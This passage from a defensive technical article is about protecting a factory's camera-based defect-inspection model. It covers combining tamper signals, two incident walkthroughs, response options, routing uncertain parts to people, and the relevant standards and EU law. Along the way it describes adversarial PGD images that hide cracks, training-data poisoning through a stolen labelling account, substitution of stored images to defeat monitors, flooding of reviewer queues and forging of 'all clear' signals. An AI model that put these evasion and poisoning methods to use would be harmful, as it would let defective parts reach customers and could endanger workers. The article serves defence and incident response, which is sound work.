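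Normal signals also lower the probability of an attack. If the tamper detector flags an image but the readings and the explanation are normal, the probability falls from 1% to about 0.3%.

The result depends heavily on the starting odds. Nobody knows these, because MITRE's catalogue contains no attack on a production-line model. If attackers alter only one image in a million, all three signals together give a probability of 2.4%. If staff have just found an intruder on the gateway and think one image in ten may be false, the tamper detector alone gives 92%.

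The ratios can also be wrong. The plant can measure how often each signal appears on unattacked parts by running the line normally for a few days. To measure how often it appears on attacked parts, the plant has to stage attacks, and a real attacker may behave differently. For example, the verifier that Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained caught only 22% to 29% of adaptive attacks at a false alarm rate of 1%. Such a detector has a ratio of about 25 instead of 99, and the three signals would then give a probability of 38%.

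### When signals share a cause

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if, among unattacked parts and among attacked parts separately, one signal doesn't make another more likely. On a real line, one cause can easily trigger several signals.

Suppose a dimming lamp causes most of the tamper detector's false alarms and also disturbs the explanations. Half of the unattacked images that the detector flags might then have an unusual explanation, instead of a tenth. Half of the attacked images also have one, so the explanation no longer adds information. Its likelihood ratio is 1 instead of 5, and the probability of attack is 33% instead of 71%.

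A failing gateway is worse because it might corrupt images and mix up readings at the same time. If such a failure triggers all three signals on just one unattacked housing in 10,000, the probability that a housing with all three signals was attacked drops to 18%.

An intruder who controls the gateway can instead keep all the signals normal by sending a stored picture of a good housing with matching readings. The three normal results would then provide almost no information, because the intruder chose them all, but multiplying their ratios would still put the chance of an attack at about one in 3.5 million.

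The plant should collect its evidence by separate routes. A scale wired directly to the controller can weigh each housing without using the gateway, and a camera that signs its images lets the plant detect swapped ones. The plant should also check how often signals occur together on normal days. If two nearly always appear together, it should count them as one signal.

Signals from separate routes still have to refer to the same housing. If one clock is two seconds slow, the plant will compare each image with readings from the neighbouring housing. Rožanec and colleagues describe a 2018 security framework by Wu and Moon with a step that matches digital and physical evidence by time and production sequence, which reduces false alarms and helps to find their cause.

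### An altered image

Suppose an intruder on the gateway uses PGD to hide cracks. The line's camera is too old to sign its images, but it keeps its own copies for a day.

At 10:14, the inspection model accepts a cracked housing. The tamper detector flags the image, so the controller sends the housing to a holding bin while the line keeps running. The records show a cavity pressure of 310 bar instead of the usual 400, and the Grad-CAM map is also unusual. The ratios above give a 71% probability of attack, and the system alerts the shift supervisor.

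The supervisor examines the housing itself and finds the crack. That proves the model was wrong, but not that anyone attacked it. So an engineer compares the camera's copy of the image with the one that reached the model. Thousands of pixels differ by up to 8 grey levels, so something changed the image on the way. If the copies had matched, the engineer would have looked for a sticker, a lighting problem or an ordinary mistake by the model.

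The engineer connects the camera directly to the line computer, bypassing the gateway. Returning to an earlier model would be a poor choice here, because images that fool one version often fool another, and the intruder could keep altering the camera's images.

The plant also has to find out which other housings are affected. If somebody last compared the two sets of images at 8:00, about 4,000 housings are in doubt. The plant holds them and runs the camera's copies of their images through the model. If a program had compared a few images every ten minutes, the number in doubt might have been closer to 300.

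Investigators need a copy of the gateway's disk before anyone reinstalls the software. Before the gateway goes back into service, the engineer also has to remove the altered images from the training store, since some may already be stored there with the model's incorrect label of "good".

### A poisoned training set

In another case, someone steals an inspector's password and relabels images of hairline cracks as "good". The plant then seals the dataset and trains model 15 on it. The dataset matches its sealed statistics because the attacker changed the labels before the plant sealed it.

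Three days after model 15 goes live, a customer returns a cracked housing. One return proves little, since every model misses some defects, so a technician runs 20 cracked reference housings past the camera. Model 14 had rejected all of them, but model 15 accepts six. A sound model that missed 5% of such cracks would miss six or more out of 20 only about three times in 10,000.

The plant searches the provenance graph to check that the stolen account had not labelled any of model 14's training images, then returns to that model within minutes. If the account had labelled any, the plant would need an even earlier version. It can also use the reference housings to check whichever model it chooses.

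Model 15 has inspected 60,000 housings. If 2% were defective and the model missed 30% of those, it accepted about 360 bad parts. A person checking every housing for five seconds would need 83 hours. Instead, the plant can run the stored images through model 14, which takes an hour at 60 milliseconds each. People then check only the housings that model 15 accepted and model 14 rejected, and the plant contacts the customers who received those housings.

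Meanwhile, two inspectors relabel everything from the stolen account, and the engineer trains model 16 on the corrected data. Before going live, model 16 has to pass the reference-housing test that model 15 skipped.

### Choosing a response

These incidents needed different responses because in one the attacker altered the images and in the other the model itself was bad. The table compares the main options for the housing line.

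| Response | Cycle time | Scrap | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| People inspect every part | Full speed needs three inspectors | Little extra | Good for obvious defects, but tired people miss faint ones |
| Hold the batch | Full speed until storage fills up | None until someone checks the parts | Keeps suspect parts away from customers |
| Return to an earlier model | A pause of a few minutes | A little more, because of drift | Good only if the earlier model is sound |
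| Use simple rules | Full speed | More good parts rejected | Covers only the defects in the rules |
| Stop safely | Production ends | Parts in the machine, and more at restart | Best when people are near moving machinery |

Holding the batch is usually a good first step on an inspection line, because it keeps bad parts from the customer and the plant can reverse it. An hour's production of 1,800 housings may fit on a few pallets, but a plant that delivers to a car factory several times a day can't hold parts for long.

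One person inspecting housings manually at five seconds each can check 12 a minute, but the line makes 30. The plant would need to have three people ready, or run the line at less than half speed.

Simple rules can keep the line running without the model. For example, the controller might reject any housing whose weight or cavity pressure is outside a fixed range. If this wrongly rejects 3% of good housings, the plant loses nearly 600 a day. A housing with the right weight and pressure but a deep scratch would still pass. The rules are best used for only a few hours, on parts whose most dangerous defects show up in the measurements. Those measurements shouldn't pass through the suspect gateway.

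Stopping production completely is rarely the best way to protect an inspection line. Plastic left in a hot barrel degrades, so the first parts after a restart are often scrap. An attacker who wants to halt production could also learn to trigger the alarm that stops it.

With robots, there is no time to gather several signals, because an arm moving at one metre per second travels two metres in the time the line takes to make a housing. Slowing the robot is a minor disruption compared with injuring someone, so even a weak sign that an attacker is interfering with its camera justifies slowing it. The protective stop should rely on a separate safety sensor. Some processes also need a controlled shutdown, because cutting the power could drop a heavy load.

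Automatic responses should only add precautions. The controller can hold a part or slow a robot by itself, but a person should approve the return to normal operation. Otherwise, an intruder who can forge an "all clear" signal could switch the protection off.

### Sending uncertain parts to people

Most plants already have one suitable response, asking a person when the model is unsure. STAR's Philips pilot used this approach for ordinary inspection. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya measured how it performs on steel defects in their 2026 *RobustDefect-LLM* study.

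Their routing rule has two conditions, confidence below 0.90 or a gap of less than 0.10 between the top two answers, but the second is redundant. Probabilities add up to 1, so if the top answer has at least 0.90, the next has at most 0.10 and the gap is at least 0.80.

The system was correct on all 33 images it decided by itself, but with so few images, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10%.

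| Model's confidence | Images | Errors | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.60 | 14 | 2 | Goes to a person |
| 0.60 to 0.90 | 223 | 0 | Goes to a person |
| 0.90 or more | 33 | 0 | System decides |

If the housing line also referred 88% of its parts, people would have to check about 17,600 a day, which would take more than 24 hours of work at five seconds each. A threshold of 0.60 would have caught both errors and sent only 5% of the images to a person. However, choosing that threshold relies on knowing where the errors were, so a plant would have to test it on new images. All the steel images showed defects, so we can't tell from the study how many good parts would need checking.

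Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya tested image degradation, not attacks, and tried the routing rule only on clean images. They don't report how many of the wrong answers on degraded images the rule would have sent to a person.

The system assigns a fixed severity to each type of defect and automatically accepts scratched parts when the model's confidence passes the threshold. An attacker who can push the confidence that high might therefore not need to hide a more serious defect, because making it look like a scratch would get the part accepted.

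The design's way of handling inspection reports is worth copying. A language model writes the report but can't change the decision. A program checks the report against the recorded result and replaces it with a standard text if they disagree. All 100 reports in the test passed this check.

To catch attacks, human reviewers should inspect the part itself, not just its picture. A crack that PGD hides from the model may still be visible on the screen, but if an attacker substitutes a stored picture of a good housing, the picture will look perfect. The plant should also send reviewers a random sample of the model's confident decisions, since attackers will aim for those. Checking one part in 100 would add 200 checks a day.

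An attacker can overwhelm reviewers by making thousands of images look uncertain. If the review queue suddenly grows, the plant should treat that as a warning and hold the batch instead of asking reviewers to work faster.

### What guidance and law require

In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and partner countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. They advise operators to understand the risks of AI, consider whether it suits a given task, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and ways to fail safely. They also advise against letting language models make safety decisions. The principles create no new legal duties.

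IEC 62443 is a series of international standards for securing industrial control systems. Plants that follow it divide their networks into zones and control the connections between them, called conduits. The housing plant might put the camera and controller in one zone and the training server in another, so that an intruder in the office network can't easily reach either. The standards also define four security levels, which range from protection against accidental misuse to protection against skilled attackers with extensive resources. They are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, and they don't specify how well a model must resist an altered image.

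*The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a US industry report published by the OT Cyber Coalition in November 2026, draws on roundtables with nearly 70 participants. It calls for more government action, with 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration on basic security, AI-enabled defences for OT and keeping services running during disruption.

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its strictest rules apply only to high-risk systems. Article 15 requires these systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, they must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, poisoned pretrained components and adversarial examples. Systems that keep learning in use must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become new training data. The article sets no minimum detection rate.

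An inspection model that only sorts connector housings would probably not be high-risk, but one that stops a robot when someone approaches could be, because it performs a safety function. Under the act as adopted in 2024, the high-risk rules for AI in products such as machinery were due to apply from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028 at the latest, so companies should check the current text of the act before planning around either date.

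The EU Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption, and to design control systems that withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. An independent body must assess safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning.

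The regulation mainly covers machinery that comes onto the market after that date, so an old moulding press doesn't automatically have to meet it. But a plant that substantially modifies a machine in a way that affects safety can take on the manufacturer's duties. Adding a camera model that controls a robot's speed might count as such a modification.

The regulation also requires machinery to collect evidence of changes to its safety software, and logs of software versions must remain available for five years after each upload. A signed log of model versions, like the one a plant would use to trace poisoned data, could provide much of this evidence.
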